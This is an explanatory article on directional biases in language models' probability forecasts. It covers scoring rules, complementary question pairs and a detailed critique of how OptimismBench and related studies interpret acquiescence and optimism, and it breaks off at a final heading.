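# Directional bias in language model forecasts and where it comes from

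## What a directional bias in a forecast is and how to measure it

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can forecast future events. A user describes a possible event, often with recent news attached, and the model replies with a probability. The best systems have become good at this. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best forecasting bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professional forecasters, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance.

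Even a good forecaster can have a directional bias, which is an error that keeps the same sign when averaged over many forecasts. Random errors mostly cancel in that average because some are too high and some too low. Researchers have found language models whose forecasts are too optimistic, lean too far toward yes or toward no, stay too close to 50%, or put too much probability on nothing changing. These are separate faults, and they are harder to tell apart than they might seem.

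### From question to score

Metaculus, a website where people and programs compete to forecast events, ran a tournament for bots in early 2026. One question asked whether Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) prints the prompt that Metaculus's own bots used for yes-or-no questions. The prompt casts the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview and gives it the question, some background, the exact criteria for the outcome, a long news summary and today's date. The model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could turn out to be no and one way it could turn out to be yes. The prompt also advises that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". The model ends its reply with a number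 from 0 to 100. The bots generally run the prompt five times and submit an aggregate of the five numbers.

A question resolves when its outcome is known and the organisers settle it as yes or no. The criteria have to be strict enough to prevent disputes about the outcome. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) asked a model about a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, which would count only if both governments signed a written agreement by 28 February 2026. Such strict criteria make "yes" harder to reach, which may be one reason most forecasting questions resolve no. In the Metaculus tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no.

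The Anthropic question resolved yes. Suppose a bot had given it 30%. The usual grade is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

For this one question the bot would score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. A forecast of 80% would have scored 0.04. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

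The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, gives forecasters a reason to report what they really believe. A little algebra shows why. If an event has a true chance q and the forecast is f, the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term reflects luck, which no forecaster can reduce. The other term is smallest when f equals q, so the score rewards honest forecasts. Because that term is squared, a forecast ten points too high worsens the score exactly as much as one ten points too low.

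### What the square hides

In an invented example, four people forecast ten events. Five are long shots, of which one happens, and five are likelier, of which three happen. Each person gives one probability to every long shot and another to every likelier event. A forecaster's signed error is their mean forecast minus the share of events that happened, which here is four in ten. A positive value means that the forecaster over-predicted.

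| Forecaster | Long shots (1 of 5 happened) | Likelier events (3 of 5 happened) | Mean forecast | Signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | 70% | 50% | +10 points | 0.21 |
| Ben | 10% | 50% | 30% | −10 points | 0.21 |
| Cleo | 10% | 70% | 40% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Dan | 30% | 50% | 40% | 0 | 0.21 |

Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan have the same Brier score, but their forecasts are wrong in different ways. Ada's probabilities are all too high, Ben's are all too low, Cleo's are too close to 0% or 100%, and Dan's are too close to 50%.

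Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, doesn't show the direction of a bias either. Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given 70% should happen 70% of the time. To compute the error, Turtel and colleagues sort forecasts into ten bins by size, take the absolute difference between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan all get 0.10. The open model GPT-OSS-120B got 0.11 in their test before they trained it to forecast, so its probabilities were off by about eleven percentage points on average, but the figure doesn't show in which direction. In the same paper, they also fit a statistical model of forecast error with a signed bias term, but they use its absolute value to compare training methods.

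The signed error is zero for both Cleo and Dan because their mistakes on the long shots offset their mistakes on the likelier events. Those mistakes show up only when the error is calculated separately for each group. The signed error is also noisy in small samples. Even if the true chances were exactly 20% and 60%, luck would typically move the share of events that happen by about 14 points in either direction on ten questions, so Ada's ten-point error could easily be luck. With a thousand independent questions of the same kind, luck would typically move the share by only 1.4 points, and a ten-point error would be clear evidence of bias.

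The Murphy decomposition, which *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) uses, can show how much a lean worsens the Brier score. It splits the score into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, which is 0.01 for every forecaster in the table. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and here it is 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on how often events happen, and here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The Brier score is therefore 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21. A forecaster who always gave the base rate, 40%, would score 0.24.

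Real margins are about as thin. Li and colleagues gave six models questions from the betting site Polymarket, without news or any other help. On events that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and a constant forecast at the base rate scored about 0.216. A uniform bias of ten percentage points would add 0.01 to any of those scores. That is roughly a third of the models' advantage over the constant forecast, though few readers would worry about a score of 0.19 instead of 0.18.

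A comparison with people can mislead too. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on 78 events from a prediction market in which Google employees trade with play money. With a very plain prompt, PaLM 2 got a Brier score of 0.122, better than the market's 0.133. Pratt and colleagues did not believe PaLM 2 was the better forecaster, because its probabilities averaged 25% against the market's 33%, and low probabilities score well when most of the events never happen, as in this set. So they scored the events that happened and the events that did not separately, and averaged the two results. On this weighted score the market did better, with 0.175 against PaLM 2's 0.196.

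The suspicion was reasonable, but the weighted score is a poor way to test it because it is no longer proper. If a quarter of all events happen, someone who always says 25% gets a weighted score of 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The score therefore rewards forecasters for raising their numbers. The published separate scores are consistent with the overall ones only if about a quarter of the 78 events happened. In that case, PaLM 2's average of 25% has a signed error close to zero, and the market's average was about eight points too high, though some of that may be luck with so few events. Showing that PaLM 2 leaned toward no would require other evidence.

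### Four biases that look alike

Optimism means giving good outcomes too much probability and bad outcomes too little. Pessimism is the reverse. Acquiescence means giving too much probability to whatever event the question names, good or bad. Its reverse is a lean toward "no". Hedging means giving forecasts closer to 50% than the forecaster's information warrants. Status quo bias means giving too little probability to change.

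An example with two railway lines can show each bias separately. One line has been shut for years and may reopen by December, while the other is running and may shut by December. Everyone in the area wants trains, so reopening is good news and closure is bad. The true chance of each change is 30%.

| | Will the shut line reopen? | Will it stay shut? | Will the running line shut? | Will it keep running? |
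|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Optimism | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Acquiescence | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Hedging | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Status quo bias | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

All three models give a 40% chance that the shut line will reopen, though each has a different fault. Also asking whether the line will stay shut identifies the acquiescent model. The optimistic and hedging models still give the same answers, and only their forecasts for the second line distinguish them.

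Even four questions can fail to reveal a bias. When change is unlikely, hedging raises the forecast probability of change and status quo bias lowers it, so a model with equal amounts of both would answer all four correctly. Only a question where change is likely would reveal the two biases, because there both lower the forecast probability of change. Hedging is also hard to prove because a forecast near 50% may just reflect how little the model knows.

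### Where a lean could come from

Developers build a language model in stages, and any stage could introduce a directional bias. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text. The result, called a base model, can continue a document but works poorly as an assistant. Post-training then turns it into a finished chat model. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer, usually as predicted by a second model trained on their choices. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Plausible explanations for a bias are easy to come up with at each stage. The pretraining text might cover plans more than their outcomes. Human raters might prefer encouraging or agreeable answers. A model trained to avoid harm might also avoid giving harmful outcomes a high probability, or might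 answer 50% where it would otherwise have refused.

So far these are only hypotheses, and testing them requires changing one stage of training while holding the others fixed. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) compared base models with the chat models made from them, which keeps pretraining constant. A difference within such a pair points to post-training but doesn't show which part of post-training caused it.

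Some possible causes of bias have nothing to do with training. The Metaculus prompt includes an instruction to give the status quo extra weight, and a model that follows it too closely will look biased toward the status quo. A prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a collection of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, instead includes a warning that "reflexive hedging" will lose the model points. Averaging five runs of one model reduces their random scatter but not a bias they share. It can also leave forecasts too close to 50%, which a correction called Platt scaling can reduce.

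### What a complementary pair can reveal

All the measures so far need outcomes, which can take years to arrive. A complementary pair can test a model today, using two questions about the same case, exactly one of which must resolve to yes. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri et al., 2023) pairs the question of whether any person frozen after death for more than a year will be revived or emulated before 2200 with the question of whether no such person will be. The two probabilities should add up to 1. The paper measures failure as the distance of the sum from 1, ignoring whether the sum is above or below 1.

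*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) refined the idea by treating forecasts as prices and computing the profit that a trader could lock in by betting against them. If a model gives 50% to Trump's election and 70% to the election of someone else, a trader can make money whoever wins. This measure has no sign either, so answers of 50% and 60% get the same value as answers of 50% and 40%. It gives the size of the contradiction but doesn't distinguish a model that says yes too often from one that says no too often.

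Keeping the sign is easy. Working out what the sign means takes some algebra. Let p be the true chance of the good outcome, v the model's optimism and a its acquiescence. Optimism raises the good outcome and lowers the bad one by the same amount, while acquiescence raises whichever outcome the question names:

P(good) = p + v + a

P(bad) = 1 − p − v + a

Adding the two lines removes both p and v:

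P(good) + P(bad) = 1 + 2a

Subtracting the second from the first removes a:

P(good) − P(bad) = 2p − 1 + 2v

So the sum gives the acquiescence and doesn't depend on the optimism. The difference depends on both the optimism and p, and we can't use it without knowing or estimating p.

Suppose a student has a 60% chance of passing an exam. One model gives 70% to "passes" and 30% to "does not pass". These sum to 100%, so there is no acquiescence, but they differ by 40 points instead of the true 20, which is ten points of optimism on each answer. Another model gives 70% and 50%. These sum to 120%, which is ten points of acquiescence on each answer, and differ by the correct 20 points, so there is no optimism. If we didn't know the true chance, we could still tell that the second model's answers were inconsistent, but we couldn't detect the first model's bias, because an unbiased model would also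 give 70% and 30% for a student with a 70% chance.

In the railway table, the two answers for each line add up to 100% in every row except the one for acquiescence, so the sum doesn't detect hedging or status quo bias either. OptimismBench's main score is P(good) + P(bad) − 100 in percentage points. By the same algebra, this equals 2a, which measures acquiescence, although Cho and Koshiyama read a positive value as optimism. The sum also provides the missing evidence on PaLM 2. Pratt and colleagues reworded the events in their set as their opposites, and on average the two forecasts added up to well below 1, which shows a lean toward no regardless of the model's signed error on the original wording.

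The derivation assumes that acquiescence is equally strong for both wordings. If a model's bias toward yes is stronger for good news than for bad, the excess ends up in the difference and counts as optimism, which is arguably the right name for it. The two questions must also be true complements. "Passes" and "fails" are not complements if the student might miss the exam, and Paleka and colleagues used a language model to filter out pairs with flaws of this kind. The equations also break down near 0% and 100%, since a forecast of 95% cannot rise by ten points.

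To measure optimism, then, a tester needs to know the outcomes. A single exam gives only a pass or a fail, but over many exams the share of passes approaches the average p. Half the difference between the two answers, plus one half, equals p + v, the model's estimate of the good outcome with acquiescence removed. If that estimate averages 70% over 200 exams and 120 of the students pass, the optimism is ten points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Distinguishing an optimism of five points from zero with reasonable confidence would take nearly 400 exams.

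Pairs are not strictly necessary once the outcomes are known. The signed error is v + a on questions that name good events and a − v on questions that name bad events. If the two sets of questions are otherwise alike, half the sum of these errors is the acquiescence and half their difference is the optimism. This method requires sorting the events into good and bad, which forecasting tournaments seldom do. Tournament questions also tend to name a change from the present state, so a lean toward no and a status quo bias both produce a negative signed error, and the signed error alone is not enough to tell them apart.

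## Sixteen models asked for the chance of success and of failure

OptimismBench, which Cho and Koshiyama released in July 2026, consists of short scenarios that could end well or badly. They sorted the events into good and bad, but they invented the events, so there are no outcomes to check the forecasts against. In one scenario, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but is unsure of some topics. In another, a neighbourhood clothing shop is thinking about selling online. Each model was asked for the probability that the student passes and, in a separate request, the probability that the student does not pass.

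There are 60 scenarios, ten each about everyday life, study, work projects, business, public policy and health habits. Cho and Koshiyama aimed for situations where a sensible estimate would be between 20% and 80%. They replaced scenarios for which every model gave nearly the same answer, and they checked the wording of any pair of questions whose answers added up to a total more than 20 points away from 100 on average. In the prompt, they asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 with a sentence or two of reasoning, and told the model to ignore whether the outcome would be good or bad. Most models answered each question ten times, and a few answered five times.

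Cho and Koshiyama define Skew as P(good) + P(bad) − 100, averaged over the scenarios. They call a model optimistic if its Skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

| Model | Developer | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | Zhipu | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | +13.1 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | +12.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | +10.3 |
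| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Alibaba | +9.6 |
| Mistral Small | Mistral | +9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | +6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Google | +5.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Google | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | −7.7 |

The 95% intervals reach two or three points either side of these figures, so chance is an unlikely explanation for any of them. Smaller models tend to score higher, by 2.9 points on average, although Mistral's two models go the other way and Claude Sonnet scores below the larger Claude Opus. The choice of model accounts for 35% of the variation between pairs of answers, the scenario for 24% and the domain for less than 4%. (An appendix gives 39%, 20% and 1%, from a slightly larger set of answers.)

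Cho and Koshiyama treat an answer of exactly 50 as a refusal and exclude it. Such answers made up between 2% and 30% of a model's total. The prompt defines 50 as "equally likely and unlikely", though, which is a reasonable estimate for a half-prepared student. The exclusion has little effect on Skew, since putting these answers back moves no model by more than 1.3 points and changes no signs. But a model that answers 50 to nearly a third of the questions may be hedging, and excluding those answers removes the evidence of it.

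### What the sign of Skew means

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had already found that models' probabilities break the rules of probability theory in ways that resemble human errors. Cho and Koshiyama point out that such work reported only the size of the violations. They improved on it by keeping the sign, but they interpret the sign as optimism, when Skew is twice the acquiescence. Skew would be zero both for a model that gave every student a 95% chance of passing and a 5% chance of not passing, and for a model that gave 5% and 95%.

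The paper's labels can be odd. In the abstract, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. This pair counts as pessimistic because its Skew is −15, even though the model rates success much more likely than failure. In an appendix, GPT-5.4 gives a 72% chance of passing the exam and a 20% chance of not passing. Cho and Koshiyama also describe this response as pessimistic, because the two numbers add up to only 92%.

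Other researchers use the same formula without interpreting the result as optimism. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), which covers the numbers that 19 models attach to verbal expressions of probability, uses it to measure a "complementarity gap" between expressions with opposite meanings. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, call the result a complement discrepancy. One of their tests uses 24 miniature worlds with two possible outcomes each, such as a token that is either red or blue. All three of the small open models they tested gave pairs of probabilities that did not add up to one, so the formula can give a nonzero result even when there is no reason to hope for either outcome.

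A forecaster can also be optimistic without it showing in the Skew. Cho and Koshiyama took their idea from the optimism bias that psychologists have documented in people. But *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) explains that support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probabilities, predicts that a person's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to about one. If that is right, a group of thoroughly optimistic people would get a Skew near zero. Cho and Koshiyama leave a comparison with people to future work, and it would be a good test of the measure.

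Skew still has some use, because inconsistent answers also tend to be inaccurate. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compared seven newer models' direct probabilities with the ones implied by their answers to simpler component questions. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found that more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across 15 models. It adds that coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

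### Good side and bad side

Cho and Koshiyama also split Skew into a good side and a bad side, which are the distances of the average P(good) and the average P(bad) from 50. They published this split for six models, from a pilot with five runs. The table shows the averages calculated from their figures. The last column is half the difference between the two averages, plus 50. Taking the difference removes the acquiescence.

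| Model | P(good) | P(bad) | Skew | P(good) without acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

The last column can show which models are more hopeful than others, because they all judged the same scenarios, but without outcomes it can't show whether any model is too hopeful. The six models differ by up to 21 points in Skew but by only five in the last column. Claude Sonnet, supposedly pessimistic, comes out slightly more hopeful than Claude Haiku and Gemini Pro, which the paper classes as optimistic. Gaps of a point or less are probably noise, and the filter on answers of 50 may have removed different scenarios for different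 models. Still, these figures give no reason to single out Sonnet as pessimistic. It stands out for giving lower probabilities to whichever outcome it is asked about.

Cho and Koshiyama partly see this. They write that GPT-5.4-mini's positive Skew comes from inflating both answers and not from optimism, but they still label the model "optimistic" in their main results. They also conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities and judges risks nearly accurately, because its average P(bad) is only about one point from 50. But 50 is the middle of the scale, and there is no reason to think it is the right answer. If 60% of such stories ended well, Sonnet's 48.9% for bad endings would be about nine points too high. If 43% did, its P(good) would be almost exactly right and its P(bad) about eight points too low.

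Questions whose correct probabilities have a known average can show which side is off without waiting for outcomes. Li, He and Li gave models texts to classify under three labels, exactly one of which applies to each text. For each label, they asked whether it applies and whether it does not. For any text, the correct probabilities must average one third on the plain questions and two thirds on the negated ones. When the open model Qwen3.8-27B wrote out its probabilities, they averaged 0.9 points too high on the plain questions and 4.6 points too high on the negated ones, so most of the excess was on the negated questions. OptimismBench has no such fixed average. To have one, it would need scenarios in which, say, exactly one of three applicants gets the job.

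### Controls, languages, added context and a warning

As a control, Cho and Koshiyama included 15 items that state the probability or let the model calculate it. For instance, one item says that a university accepts 25% of applicants, and another involves the chance of drawing a heart from a deck of cards. Every model's two answers added up to exactly 100 on these items. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the distortion appears when a model has to construct a probability and disappears when it can read one off. That fits the data, but the control doesn't test for optimism, because an optimistic model could also answer 25% when the item states that figure.

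Potash got similar results from newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The prompts contained records to reason from, such as an inspection log or the track records of several news sources, and many described the evidence only in words such as "usually". The models' probabilities for an exhaustive set of possibilities typically summed to within 0.02 of one. None of the 16 models in OptimismBench's main results belongs to this newer generation, so the benchmark's figures may be out of date. But Potash's items don't show how the newer models would handle a scenario about a half-prepared student, which offers far less to calculate with than an inspection log.

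Language made little difference. Cho and Koshiyama ran 17 models in English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian, and each model's Skew had the same sign in all six. The standard deviation was 7.2 points between models and 1.5 points between languages for the same model. This suggests that a model's tendency to overstate or understate the chance of named events isn't a quirk of English wording. Mistral Small varied most, from +9.6 in English to +20.1 in Chinese. The averages for each language range from +6.5 to +8.1 in the paper's table, but from +5.0 to +6.4 in its text. Qwen3-32B, which is not among the 16 models in the main results, scored slightly below zero in every language, so negative scores aren't confined to Anthropic's models.

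One sentence of added context moved the estimates much more. Cho and Koshiyama added either an encouraging detail, such as a startup founder's ten years of industry experience, or a discouraging one, such as the founder never having run a startup. The swing between the two versions averaged 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 points for Claude Sonnet. They call this narrative susceptibility, but experience is evidence that a good forecaster should react to, and without outcomes nobody can tell whether 20 points is too much. A more worrying result comes from their test that presents evidence of increasing strength in four steps. The probability should keep moving in one direction, but in English, five models moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of the comparisons.

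The test of whether a prompt can correct the bias runs into the problem with Skew again. Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They set this fall of about 3.6 points against the model's Skew of +10.0 and conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias. Skew, however, adds two estimates together. If the mean covers both kinds of question, Skew fell by about seven points, which is most of the original ten. (A mean of 49.5 would itself imply a Skew of −1, so the two figures can't come from the same set of answers.)

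A model that followed the warning would lower P(good) and raise P(bad). If it changed both by the same amount, its mean estimate and Skew would stay the same, and the experiment would show no effect even though the warning had fully worked. The fall in the mean suggests that GPT-5.4 lowered its numbers overall, which is not what the warning was meant to do.

Averaging P(good) with 100 − P(bad) removes a nonzero Skew by arithmetic, so no warning is needed, but it leaves any optimism unchanged. Imel and Qi tried this averaging in a simulation in which models repeatedly revise their probabilities after seeing each other's. It lowered the Brier score averaged over the two wordings, but by the final round it beat the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models.

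In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama applied the Skew formula to two other kinds of question. When the models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative, six of the seven had a negative Skew, from −13.2 for GLM-4.5-Air to −69.6 for Llama 3.3-70B, while Mistral Large had +5.5. When the models rated the significance of opportunities and of risks, all seven had a positive Skew, between +16.2 and +42.3. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models are cautious in recommending actions but favor the upside when weighing factors.

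The opposite signs may only mean that the models rated most things as important and recommended few of them. Llama's −69.6 means that its scores for acting and for not acting added up to about 30 out of 100, so it recommended neither strongly. It didn't have to choose one. In one scenario, a council can approve a bike lane proposal as it stands or postpone it for further study, and a sensible adviser might want neither. The scores for the significance of opportunities and of risks have even less reason to add up to 100, since a new business can have plenty of both. It is also not entirely clear what the models were asked, because an appendix prints a different significance prompt, which asks for three factors and whether each is positive or negative.

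### Base models and chat models

To find out where Skew comes from, Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 pairs of base and chat models. The two models in each pair differ only in post-training. The last number in each name below is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Usable base answers | Skew, base | Skew, chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | at least 91% | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
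| Qwen3-1.7B | at least 91% | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | at least 91% | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | at least 91% | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | at least 91% | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | at least 91% | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | at least 91% | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58–63% | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58–63% | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
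| Gemma-2-2b | at least 91% | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 11% | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. If each change were a coin toss, the probability would be 1 in 32 for the Qwen result and 1 in 16 for the Llama result, as Cho and Koshiyama report. These figures make the evidence look stronger than it is. Models from one family share much of their training, so their changes are not independent, and if skew had moved the other way in every pair of a family, that would also have counted as a pattern.

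Base models often fail to reply in the requested format, and around 40% of the answers from the two Llama-3.1 base models were unusable. Cho and Koshiyama report that these failures were unrelated to whether the question named the good or the bad outcome, which rules out the most obvious source of distortion. Only about one in nine of the Mistral base model's answers was usable, so the change of −2.8 for Mistral means little. They present the Mistral and Gemma results as single-pair pilots.

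The paper also says that post-training compresses the bias in all five Qwen pairs, but its table shows this for only three. In the other two the bias grew, from almost zero to −15.5 in Qwen3-4B and from −12.4 to −21.4 in Qwen3-1.7B. Elsewhere the paper describes the shift more carefully, as a move toward less optimism rather than toward neutrality. Its claim that post-training amplifies optimism in Llama doesn't fit well either, since three of the four Llama base models started below zero. In the smallest, post-training brought the sum of the two answers much closer to 100.

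For Qwen, post-training seems to set only the direction in which the bias changes, although the abstract makes the larger claim that it sets the sign of the bias. The chat models in the table range from −21.4 to +9.0, and the much larger Qwen3-235B has +11.2 in the main results. Skew broadly rises with size among the Qwen3 chat models, whereas Cho and Koshiyama found the opposite trend at three of the four companies they compared.

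The comparison shows that post-training can change acquiescence a great deal. With pretraining held fixed, the sum of the two answers moved by as much as 53.5 points, so a chat model's tendency to give high or low numbers doesn't come only from the pretraining text. The paper doesn't report P(good) and P(bad) separately for these pairs, so it doesn't show whether post-training also changed optimism. It should be possible to find out from the data Cho and Koshiyama have released. Both models in a pair were given the same scenarios, so half the change in P(good) − P(bad) would be the change in optimism.

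The same split could also help show whether the base models were judging the scenarios at all. Skew equals twice the mean answer minus 100, so the Llama-3.2-1B base model's skew of −33.7 means its answers averaged about 33. A program that wrote 33 every time, without reading the question, would get nearly the same score. Some of the shift after post-training may therefore come from a change in the number the model writes by default, or from the model starting to respond to the question. Base models also differ in how much they already behave like assistants. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studies how misleading cues, such as a suggested answer in the prompt, sway the answers of five pairs of base and chat models. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B followed such cues about as often as the chat models did, so it may be a different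 kind of starting point from a Llama base model.

### How far the sign depends on the question

Several other tests of the same models found a different sign, which should not happen if post-training gave each model a fixed amount of acquiescence. Imel and Qi found that paired answers from a Qwen3-4B chat model added up to 1.18 on average, or +18 on the Skew scale, whereas Cho and Koshiyama reported −15.5 for Qwen3-4B. The two studies may have used different releases, and Imel and Qi's prompts also included the model's previous estimate and those of its neighbours in a simulated network. Even so, a gap of more than 30 points is hard to reconcile with a stable trait.

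Li, He and Li found that one model's probabilities for a statement and its negation could add up to more or less than 100% on the same questions, depending on how they were measured. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote its probabilities as numbers, the total was about 5 points too high. When the researchers instead measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes", the total was about 26 points too low. By this second method, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

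Single-word answers can also lean toward "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) rephrased questions about legal texts with two named options as yes-or-no questions. In English, this raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203% in five chat models. Four of the five also leaned toward "no" when Braun asked whether they disagreed, where "no" means agreement. Cho and Koshiyama cite this work as a benchmark for "yes-bias", although Braun found nearly the reverse. Two of Braun's models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, also appear in OptimismBench, with Skews of +21.9 and +13.1. A model can apparently give inflated probabilities to the events a question names and still favour the word "no".

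The effect of post-training may also depend on the task. On OptimismBench, post-training raised the answers of Llama models. But across 1,222 political questions in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the average probability of "yes" fell from 57.8% in the base version of Llama 8B to 44.4% in the chat version, and from 55.2% to 50.4% for Llama 70B. Some of the fall could reflect a change in political opinions rather than in readiness to say yes. 404 Media reported on a study by Cheung and co-authors that found a yes-no bias in chat models that people don't show, and that fine-tuning may have introduced.

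### Reward design as a possible cause

Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the families differ because their developers rewarded different things. In their account, Qwen's post-training used a reward weighted toward truthfulness and robustness, while Llama 3's was weighted toward helpfulness, which other research has linked to overconfident answers. Gemma 2 learned partly by imitating a larger conversational model. They present these as hypotheses to be tested by examining the reward models, which score answers during training.

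Even if Llama's reward did cause overconfidence, that would not by itself explain a higher Skew. Ordinary overconfidence pushes forecasts away from 50%. It would turn answers of 70% and 30% into 80% and 20%, which still add up to 100%. To raise Skew, the reward would have to favour confidence in whatever the question states, including that the student will not pass. That could happen if raters like answers that go along with the question, but this is a different hypothesis and needs its own evidence. The families also differ in their training data and in much else besides the reward, so many other explanations would fit the same results.

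A direct test would train one base model several times and change only the reward. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which studies other cognitive biases, shows how to set up a similar test with open models. It fine-tunes the same pretrained model repeatedly on the same instructions with different random seeds to measure how much the biases vary by chance. It then uses two models with different pretraining and different instruction data to separate the effects of pretraining from those of the instruction data. Biases rose consistently after instruction tuning in the T5 model, while in OLMo one rose and two fell. Cho and Koshiyama have only one chat model for each base model, so they can't tell how much of a shift would recur if the developer ran the same training again.

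## What happens when a forecasting question is reversed

The scenarios in OptimismBench are invented, so they never resolve. For a real event, a researcher can ask a model for the probability of the event and of its opposite, then wait for the outcome. Two studies from 2024 tested models on real events and found biases in opposite directions.

### A lean toward yes and a lean toward no

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, tested twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, with topics from interest rates to Indian air quality. They put each question to each model three times within 48 hours of its opening and collected 1,007 forecasts. The mean forecast was 57% and the median was 60%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened, so the mean signed error was about +12 points. They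 suggest that this may be a machine version of acquiescence, the tendency of people answering surveys to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

The evidence for this is weak. The paper reports that the mean forecast, 57%, was significantly above 50%, but it should be compared with the 45% of events that happened. The reported test statistic, 86.2, looks like a comparison with zero. Against 50%, the paper's figures give about 11. The sample of outcomes is also small, because the 1,007 forecasts cover only 31 events. If each event had a 57% chance, 14 or fewer would happen a little over one time in ten. Hedging alone would not push a mean from 45% past 50%, but optimism could if most of the events were welcome. Asking the questions in reverse would have helped to distinguish optimism from acquiescence.

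Pratt and colleagues reversed their questions, for example by changing "Candidate A becomes president" to "Candidate A does not become president". They report that PaLM 2's average forecast was 25.3% for the original events and 60.4% for the reversed ones. These averages add up to about 86% instead of 100%, which means a lean toward no of about seven points on each answer.

Both studies tested PaLM 2, so the opposite signs may come partly from the prompts. Schoenegger and colleagues told the models to write out their reasons before giving a probability, but Pratt and colleagues asked for the probability straight away in their reversal test. When they had PaLM 2 give a rationale first, its probabilities were consistently higher.

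### How a lean can pass for skill

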